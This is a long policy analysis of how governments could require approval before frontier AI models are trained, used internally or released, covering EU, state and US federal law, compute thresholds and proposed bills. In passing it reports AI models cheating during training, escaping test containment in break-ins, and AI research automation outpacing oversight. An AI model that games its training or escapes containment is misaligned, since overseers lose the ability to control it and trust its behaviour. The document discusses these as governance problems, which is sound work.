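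The same review shows that speed alone does not justify requiring approval, because faster research also brings useful results sooner, and a company could double its pace while keeping its models under good control. Governments could reasonably require approval for using new models in AI research once a company's pace has doubled for a sustained period mainly because of AI, provided officials would examine whether the company can control those models. Below that threshold, requiring companies to disclose the speed-up would bring most of the benefit with less burden. Anthropic was at or near the threshold in October 2026 and Google DeepMind was not. This difference favours a rule that depends on a measured speed-up over one that covers every company's internal use, or the outright bans that some legislators want.

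How long a government can wait for better measurements depends on whether AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Cotra calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. A regulator that waited to be certain about the figure of 2 might then find that the true figure had risen well above it. If the later shortage of computing power that Davidson describes arrives, the speed-up could level off and leave more time. The evidence from 2026 is not enough to tell whether the speed-up will compound or level off.

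A law that set its threshold at a twofold speed-up would also have to specify how to measure the speed-up. In 2026, Anthropic could have reported a speed-up of 12 times based on its staff's impressions, 8 times based on its code, or 1.9 times based on its capability index.

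## What present law requires before release

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to get permission before it trains a model or uses one internally. They impose some duties before release, mostly to assess and report risks. A federal executive order adds a voluntary review.

| Law or order | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Duties for internal use |
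|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, or putting an AI system into service | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training a frontier model | Published framework, confidential risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Much the same, plus registration |
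| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Risk assessments, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | A developer's decision to take part | None |

The heaviest duties in the state laws fall only on large developers.

### Internal use under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The power to restrict access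 resembles a stop order, but a developer does not need the Commission's consent to start selling a model.

It is unclear whether the rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the Act distinguishes between models and systems. A system is one or more models combined with other components, such as an interface and software tools. The Act applies to a system once somebody puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, however, the article on scope refers only to placing them on the market.

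Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out how the Act could still cover internal use:

1. A model can do little inside a company until engineers connect it to code, computing power and other tools. This makes it part of a system.
2. When the company lets its staff use that system, it puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service.

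On this reading, the Act would apply to a model that a company uses to automate AI research, even if the company never sold it. Kwon and Casper also think the Act would cover most general-purpose models in internal use. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and potentially more dangerous.

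Opponents can cite the same recital, which also exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines set a similar limit, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Whether the exemption covers AI research therefore depends largely on whether that research is essential for providing a product. A company would find this hard to deny if its internal model wrote most of the training code for the next model it planned to sell. It would have a better case for exempting a prototype used only in experiments.

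A further weakness is that the argument relies on a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad reading of a different recital. One article excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this exclusion creates a loophole for unreleased models like the ones OpenAI was testing in July. However, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

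Most frontier developers are American, but Pistillo argues that the Act could still apply if a company's European staff use an internal system, or use research results that the system produced elsewhere. A company might avoid both conditions by keeping its best model, and that model's results, away from its European offices.

Pistillo's argument is more convincing for a model that staff use every day than for one still in testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system enters service, so starting a training run would not by itself bring a developer under the Act. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that it may not require developers to report future incidents. One of the two models in that incident was already on sale, whereas the next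 incident might involve only models that no customer has used.

Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company that has signed the Code may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is similar to an internal approval requirement, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. It must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Before then, the main document the Commission sees is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

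### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 avoids the EU's difficulty by mentioning internal use explicitly. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

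The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its work. Anthropic began wide internal use of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. If that use counts as extensive, California law already required the company to review its assessments at that point, though it did not require the 24-hour review itself. A company that gives a model to only 20 researchers, who use it to run thousands of experiments, could argue that this use is not extensive, even though it may speed up AI research far more than if the whole staff used the model to write emails.

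SB 53 counts computation used for retraining towards its compute threshold, as Huxiu notes. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into pretraining and several later rounds.

Late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The reduced penalty is small for a company that spends billions on computing power. The attorney general enforces the law but cannot use it to forbid a developer from training or using a model.

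New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that they bring the act closer to California's law. The amended act repeats the phrase about extensive internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

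New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This is a form of registration, though it is the closest any of these state laws comes to a check before training. Kwon and Casper note that the statement helps the state identify developers without revealing what internal systems they have. The requirement also covers only models with some connection to New York.

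The department's power to make rules might matter more. The department could perhaps define "extensively", which would give developers in New York a clearer idea of when their duties begin.

Illinois goes further than either state on checking what companies report. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Huxiu's commentary says that developing a model is enough to trigger the law, but that the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. The law affects earlier stages indirectly, through the audits and through assessments of risk from internal use. An auditor may discover that a company ignored its own safety procedures only after staff have been using the model for months.

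### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the rules in the EU, California and New York with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these rules deal with internal use.

The European dispute and the word "extensively" both leave it unclear what the laws cover, and little had changed by December. New York kept California's wording when it amended its law, and lawyers were still arguing about the EU's rules in the autumn.

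A one-off assessment suits a product that stays the same after testing, but developers can keep changing their internal systems. Under the EU's Code, a company must reassess a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier safety case. But the company could decide that each small change is immaterial, even if the changes together make the model much more capable.

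California and New York let developers decide which model changes require a new disclosure, but they also require the quarterly summaries. Three months is a long time if AI is speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing roughly twice as fast as before, and at that rate each summary would cover six months of progress at the old pace.

*Missing information* makes the other problems harder to fix. Users, journalists and independent researchers can find faults in a model once a company releases it, but they have no access to an internal one. Regulators can demand documents, but they first need to know that a model exists and that the law covers it, and often only the developer can tell them. Officials cannot easily check the quarterly summaries because they omit the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work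 on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

The changes since January have narrowed this last gap more than the others. The Commission can now enforce the EU's rules, New York will have a register of developers, and Illinois will have audits. Employees are another source of information, and California protects those who work on safety risks if they report concerns, although late amendments removed contractors from this protection. None of these measures lets a regulator continuously see which models a company is using internally and for what purposes.

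### Federal review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

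Even a developer that takes part can use its model internally before the review begins. Anthropic announced partner access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. A 30-day review ending that day would have begun 12 days after internal use did. The 90-day period in the draft would have begun in early January, before staff had the model.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The government therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for requiring approval before training or release, but the clause does not remove the government's powers under other laws.

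*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory, but Congress has not passed it. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company would become subject to it as soon as it took steps to start such a training run. The company would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that did not comply could not deploy its system.

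The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody, so this ban would not affect internal use. The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to developers that refuse to join the programme or hand over material, so Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the problem when they find no means of enforcement against purely internal systems. In practice, though, the department would struggle to fine a company for withholding a system the department did not know about. A company could also dispute whether a model it uses only for its own research is "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill requires.

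The bill would not create much of an approval requirement at release either. Developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, so a company that cooperated could release a model that had done badly on every test. However, the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements.

### Powers the US government already has

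A president who wanted an approval requirement without waiting for Congress would have to use existing laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, surveyed these laws in about 2024. Its paper, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, but that several existing powers could support parts of one. The institute deliberately included some powers that a government is unlikely to use.

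The Defense Production Act offers the most direct route to requiring government approval before training. President Biden's administration used it to require a form of notification, in which developers reported on their training runs and safety tests. The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its licence conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of training dangerous models. But no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and LawAI thought it unlikely to be used this way. When LawAI wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2025, so any plan to use it would depend on Congress having renewed it.

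Export controls could affect internal use. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export software on its control list, and "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. If the department added the weights of certain frontier models to the list, a developer might need a licence before some of its foreign employees could work with them. This would seriously constrain AI companies, which recruit researchers worldwide. But it would be a poor safety check, because a company could avoid the licence requirement by limiting the work to staff who did not need one, and the model would be just as dangerous.

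The Commerce Department can impose some export controls quickly. In August 2022 it sent the chip maker Nvidia a letter that immediately required a licence for exporting certain chips to China and Russia. Controls on publishing a model would be easier to challenge in court, since the constitution protects free speech and courts struck down similar limits on encryption software in the 1990s. LawAI thinks that controls on software a company keeps private would usually avoid this problem.

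Emergency economic powers are less useful for these purposes. They let the president regulate transactions with a foreign country or its citizens during a national emergency. The government might use them to require a safety evaluation before an American company sold access to its model abroad, but they would have little effect on a model that stayed inside the company.

Federal contracts look more practical. The government could require its AI contractors to follow set safety practices during training, and could bar them from releasing a large model until an expert had certified it. Contracts could presumably also require approval before a contractor used a new model internally for AI research. LawAI thought the government was reasonably likely to use funding conditions in some form, and expected courts to uphold safety conditions in AI contracts. A developer could avoid these conditions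 by giving up federal money. To make that harder, the government could also forbid its contractors to do business with companies that did not comply. LawAI called that step novel and aggressive but thought it would probably survive in court.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its settlements have made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. It could seek similar settlements from developers that ignored basic safety practices, but it would have to proceed case by case and show that consumers were likely to be harmed. Showing likely harm would be especially difficult for a model that no consumer had used.

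An approval requirement based on an executive order would also be easy for the next president to revoke. Biden's order requiring reports on training runs lasted less than 15 months before Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

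## Approval before a large training run

A law that requires approval before training has to identify risky runs by something people can estimate in advance, usually the amount of computation. Because no model exists yet, officials have to judge the developer's plans.

### From application to finished model

Suppose a law requires approval for any training run of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

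The developer first estimates the size of its run. If it plans to use 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster does 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, the run reaches the approval threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so it needs approval if it will last longer than that.

The word "useful" matters because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second, and the example assumes that the developer gets 40% of that. A developer that wanted to avoid applying could assume a lower percentage.

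Officials can check the estimate against the model's design. For the most common type of language model, training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The 100,000 chips could do this in about a month, so if the developer has reserved them for half a year, officials should ask how it plans to use the other five months.

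The application would include a safety and security plan. A useful plan would name the data centre, the people who have access to the model's weights, and the protections against theft. It would also describe the kinds of training the developer plans to do, the tests it will run on snapshots of the model, and the results that would make it stop the run.

Officials could refuse the application, but they would probably approve it with conditions more often. They might require the developer to keep test machines off the internet, or to let outside experts try to break in before the run starts.

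During the run, the developer reports on its progress. It makes more sense to tie these reports to the amount of computation used than to require them monthly, because a monthly report would arrive after the run had ended. On this cluster, a report after every 10^25 operations would arrive about every three days.

If its plans change in an important way, the developer has to apply again. Doubling the computation should clearly count, unlike replacing broken chips. Changes in the kind of training are harder to classify, although they may matter more. A developer could train a model to persist and to work with other agents, as OpenAI did with its prototype, without making a run much longer.

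### Why the threshold is usually computation

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons for basing regulatory thresholds on computation. Nobody can train a model without it. Developers can estimate it before a run, and others can verify it afterwards if they have access to the right records or machines. Large amounts are also so expensive that a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

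The computation used in training is also a rough indicator of how capable a model will be. As developers increase it, along with the data and the number of parameters, the model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. The model's practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. The article therefore recommends using a computation threshold only to pick out models for closer examination.

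A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. It covers more and more developers, because they keep using more computation. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A developer that started at 7 × 10^24 operations and kept up with that growth would pass the threshold of 10^26 in about two years. Meanwhile, it becomes easier to build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

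### Ways to stay below the threshold

A developer could split the run. It might do 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and then start what it calls a new run of 5 × 10^25 operations from the same weights. Training the model would take 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither run would cross the threshold.

Counting all the computation that went into a model would force the developer in the example to apply before its second run. By then, the first run would already have produced a model that thieves could steal, so officials would be too late to set security conditions for that run. There is also no agreed standard for what to count, according to the law journal article, and most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the generation of artificial training data.

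A model can stay below a training threshold even if the law counts later training that greatly changes what the model can do. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 5 × 10^24 to turn the result into a capable agent. The total is still below a threshold of 10^26, although the last 5% of the computation may have made most of the difference to the model's abilities. A training threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses while it answers.

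Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computation. Research cited in the article found that these improvements have the same effect as doubling the computation used for training every nine months. At that rate, a developer three years from now could match today's run of 10^26 operations with about 6 × 10^24. In the worked example, 6,250 chips could then do in 29 days what takes 100,000 chips today.

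That estimate was made before AI sped up AI research as much as it has in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in pace, which by Cotra's calculation requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Algorithmic efficiency would then double every three months instead of every nine, and the sixteenfold saving would take one year instead of three. This is a rough calculation for one leading company, but it suggests that legislators should not rely on the older figure.

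Developers can also use a technique called distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate a large number of answers written by a stronger one. The smaller model gains abilities that took far more computation to create.

Counting the computation used to generate the answers would hardly help. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token, so a model with 200 billion parameters can generate a trillion tokens with 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. A law could also count the computation used to train the stronger model, but it might then cover thousands of small models whose training data contain text generated by a chatbot.

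These weaknesses matter less for the leading developers than for those catching up. A company trying to build the world's best model will usually combine better algorithms with as much computation as it can afford, so its main runs will stay above the threshold, while a company trying to reproduce last year's best model can stay below it. The threshold would therefore cover most runs that might produce new abilities, but not the smaller runs that later reproduce those abilities at companies whose security may be worse.

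Legislators can slow this erosion by letting a regulator change the compute threshold. But lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would require approval for many more harmless runs. At some point the regulator would need to look at what models can do, which is not possible before training.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains one of the most detailed plans for approval before training. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that would issue three licences.

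A *training licence* would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the number in the worked example. The 100,000 chips would exceed this threshold in less than three days. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous.

A *compute licence* would cover data centres and cloud companies with a capacity above 10^17 operations a second. Operators would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. About 100 H100 chips have that capacity in theory, and at 40% of their maximum speed they would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 operations. The low threshold makes it harder to spread a run over many small data centres, but it would also require licences for clusters that could not carry out a large run alone.

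An *application licence* would cover products that developers build on a licensed model. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), which contains the version for the United States, would require developers to declare the product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product was similar to one already licensed and did not make the model much more capable.

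ControlAI would also ban some abilities, even in models below the thresholds. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their test environments, or improve other AI systems. The last ban would rule out automating AI research, regardless of the developer's safety plan. The regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal cases. A separate board would set the thresholds, so it could change them without waiting for legislators.

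### A Senate bill that puts the decision at release

The U.S. Senate bill S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, is much more cautious. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with a bipartisan group of four other senators. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The bill would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. It relied on notification while a model was being developed, with developers reporting on their cybersecurity and their efforts to find and reduce dangerous abilities. Data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second would also have had to report to the office. That is the capacity of about 100,000 H100 chips and a thousand times ControlAI's figure.

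The office could not have refused approval until a developer wanted to release a model. The developer would have tested the model with an evaluation designed by the office and sent in the results. The office could then have started a review, which it would have had to finish within 90 days. It could have forbidden the release if the model's risks to national security had not been reduced enough. It would have had to explain a refusal, and the developer could have asked for another review.

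Only biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks counted, so the office could not have required developers to test whether a model could automate AI research or evade human control.

The bill's definition of a covered model also made its early duties uncertain. A model had to be either general-purpose or specialised in a dangerous field, to have used more than 10^26 operations, and to be "accessible to users in the United States". A model that has not finished training has no users. The bill did treat a company as a developer once it took steps to start a training run, so its sponsors evidently meant to cover that stage. But a company with no plans to release its model could have argued that the bill did not apply, unless its own employees counted as users.

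To keep its thresholds current, the bill had the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. Even at the older rate of progress in algorithms, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six in two years, and Congress would still have had to act on the recommendation.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 and H.R.10538). The bill combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause and a system of approval. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

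*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and defines the term in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

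*The pause* stops the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has written its rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these rules would make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. How the department wrote the rules would probably determine whether a company had to wait for an answer to its plan, and so whether it needed approval before training.

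The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that there are six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, get around restrictions to hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and change the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban explicitly covers internal deployment.

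| | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | Licence above 10^25 operations | No separate licence, but a ban on AI that improves AI | Licence for products built on the model |
| S.5616 | Reports on testing and security | Outside the office's review | Evaluation and notice, after which the office may forbid release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then submission of plans | Ban on superintelligence and precursor traits | Approval by the new department |

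The sponsors base their case largely on the summer's break-ins. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from his Senate office, Sanders argues that companies that admit they are losing control of a technology should not make it more powerful. The statement also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to handle, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to work within limits based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call.

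*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gives it little chance in a Republican Congress. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty".

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he also hopes for medical breakthroughs. They therefore disagree about how much of that progress depends on the most advanced systems.

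Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. People could dispute whether METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill doesn't qualify the word "automate" in this way. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

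The first objection is convincing, and it also applies to the definition of superintelligence. Axios reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president thought the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A bill that bans systems that *match* human performance might cover Astra immediately. The new department would then have little to approve, because the law would already ban most systems whose developers had reason to apply.

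Banning systems with precursor traits also fits badly with how training works, because a trait can appear during a run that the developer had good reason to think was legal. The developer would then possess a banned system, and whether it had been reckless would depend on how well it could have predicted the result. Requiring approval before the run would at least settle what the developer had to watch for.

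Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill even though he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, considers a permanent ban in one country too broad and expects it to leave the United States behind. He also thinks that measuring AI against people is harder than the bill assumes, and that the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones. He wrote this on the day of the announcement, almost three weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill itself.

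Marcus prefers a proposal from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI risk. Before training a system with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, a developer would have to show an independent authority, "with high assurance", that it could control the system, and get the authority's approval. This restriction would be easier to lift than the ban, since the authority could give permission without a new act of Congress. But no developer could offer such assurance in 2026, so for the most advanced systems the proposal would at first have much the same effect as a pause.

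By November, according to Reason, Casar had told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. Such a bill would need the definition that the September bill lacks.

### Judging a plan instead of a model

One objection to every form of approval before training is that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it exists. An engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a bridge will hold, but an official can't tell from a training plan whether a model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems. The official can only predict roughly how well the model will predict text.

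*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a sudden jump in ability during the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions had almost no success at arithmetic, but at around 2 × 10^22 training operations the results suddenly rose well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests. A model that gets more and more digits of a sum right gets no credit until every digit is correct, so steady progress looks sudden. The paper responds that the exact answer is often what matters.

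This dispute matters to regulators because, if the leaps come from the scoring, finer measurements on smaller models could give officials some warning. If they do not, even perfect tests of smaller models would miss some dangers. Either way, officials would need such measurements for each ability they worry about, and they might not think of every ability that should worry them.

An official who cannot tell dangerous plans from harmless ones may approve nearly everything, which delays training without protecting anyone, or refuse nearly everything, which amounts to a ban. The objection is therefore a good reason not to base approval on a forecast of the model's abilities.

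But officials can ask for precautions that are worth having no matter how the model turns out. Protection against theft is the clearest case, because it has to be in place before the run produces weights worth stealing.

Containment is similar, because developers test snapshots while training continues. Before approving a run, an official could require proof that the test machines have no route to the internet. That might have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but probably not the one at OpenAI, because OpenAI's plan would have described its controls as adequate. Officials would have learned little from reading about OpenAI's test environment, so they would have needed to send in experts to attack it.

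The developer and the officials can also agree on stopping points. In the run of 10^26 operations, they might schedule a test after every 2 × 10^25 operations, or roughly every six days. They would decide in advance which results stop the run. For instance, the run might stop if a snapshot of the model finds previously unknown flaws in a major operating system without human help, as Mythos Preview did. The developer would then have to improve its security and get permission to continue.

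Agreeing on stopping points before the run is important because stopping is expensive. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. The developer could use the chips for other work, but its managers would still be under pressure to decide that a worrying result was not so bad. Agreed stopping points would turn the promises that Sanders and Casar complain about into conditions that somebody outside the company can enforce.

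Such tests can miss things. A snapshot from the middle of pretraining is not yet a working assistant, so testers have to train it further before its abilities show. Testers also find only what they test for. OpenAI's models cheated more and more during training, and a stopping point would have helped only if someone had thought to measure cheating.

Opponents can fairly answer that a law could impose most of these precautions without requiring permission. This works well for rules that are the same for every run, but stopping points have to fit the particular model, and somebody has to decide whether they are strict enough.

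A lighter kind of approval could handle that decision. The developer would file its plan and could start after, say, 30 days unless officials objected. They could object to poor security, an untested containment system or missing stopping points, all of which they can judge before any model exists. They could not refuse a run just because they suspected the model would be too capable.

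## Approval before internal use

Once a model has been trained, officials can test it instead of judging a plan. But testing the model requires running it, which is already a form of internal use.

### Testing before approval

Stix and colleagues think a company can learn whether a model is safe to use internally only by testing it beforehand or waiting for something to go wrong. But testing can itself cause harm, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's tests led to the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argues that testing AI is more like testing a pathogen, which can leak out of the laboratory, than like driving a faulty prototype car on the carmaker's own grounds, which doesn't endanger pedestrians elsewhere.

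A law could require approval before a model did any real work, but let developers test it without approval if they used isolated machines, a small named team and a time limit. Stix and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in American chemical law. A manufacturer that wants to try out a new substance with customers can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for an exemption from the usual notice. The manufacturer has to state how much it will make, how many people will receive the substance or come into contact with it, how long the trial will last and how the trial differs from full-scale production.

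Such limits would stop a company from using a model across its business while officials were still deciding whether to approve it. They would not have made OpenAI's tests safe, because the company believed its test environment was isolated.

### Four possible triggers

The law would also have to specify when testing ends and work begins.

The simplest trigger for approval is the first use by anyone outside the test team. Companies can identify this moment, since Anthropic was able to date it to 24 February for Mythos Preview. But a developer could avoid the trigger by enlarging the test team. If 300 engineers try a model on their own code and report its mistakes, the company can call them all testers. It might do this in good faith, because a model can move gradually from an experiment to something the company relies on, as Kwon and Casper point out. A cap on the number of testers would help,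 as would a ban on using the model's output in products or research. The law should also count other AI systems as users. Otherwise, thousands of AI agents could use the model without any new person getting access.

A second possibility is to require approval before a model can act on the company's systems, for example by changing production code or reading passwords. Companies already control such access with software that keeps records, which an inspector could check. To get around the rule, an engineer could paste the model's commands into a terminal without reading them, so that officially the model only gave advice. The new model could also send instructions to an older, approved model. Kwon and Casper describe internal set-ups in which one AI system decides which others to call on. The law would therefore have to cover indirect access too.

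Giving a model permission to start training runs is a narrower trigger for approval, aimed directly at AI research automation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) says developers should be able to detect agents that start unauthorised runs, and suggests limiting the computation that agents can use for experiments. A developer could avoid this trigger by having an employee click "start" on hundreds of model-designed runs a day. It could also split the work into many small runs, so a limit would have to apply to the weekly total as well as to each run.

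The fourth trigger is the share of research that AI does. Clymer and colleagues propose a test for when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". A company meets the test if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers.

If all staff contribute equally, dismissing half of them halves output. If AI makes staff *s* times as productive, giving it up reduces output by a fraction of 1 − 1/*s*, which is more than half whenever *s* is above 2. Cotra's estimate that AI makes research labour at Anthropic four to nine times as fast would put the company well past the threshold. But respondents to METR's survey in May thought AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, which would not put a company past it. A company could choose whichever estimate suited it, because no company will dismiss half its researchers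 to find out which is right.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures that are easier to audit. One compares the computation used for experiments that AI designed and coded with the amount used for people's experiments. Another compares what a company spends on running models for research with what it pays its researchers. Both describe the company as a whole, so they could help decide which companies the law should cover but would not show which models needed approval. The clearest times to require those companies to apply would be before they give a model access to company systems or permission to start training runs.

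### What an application would contain

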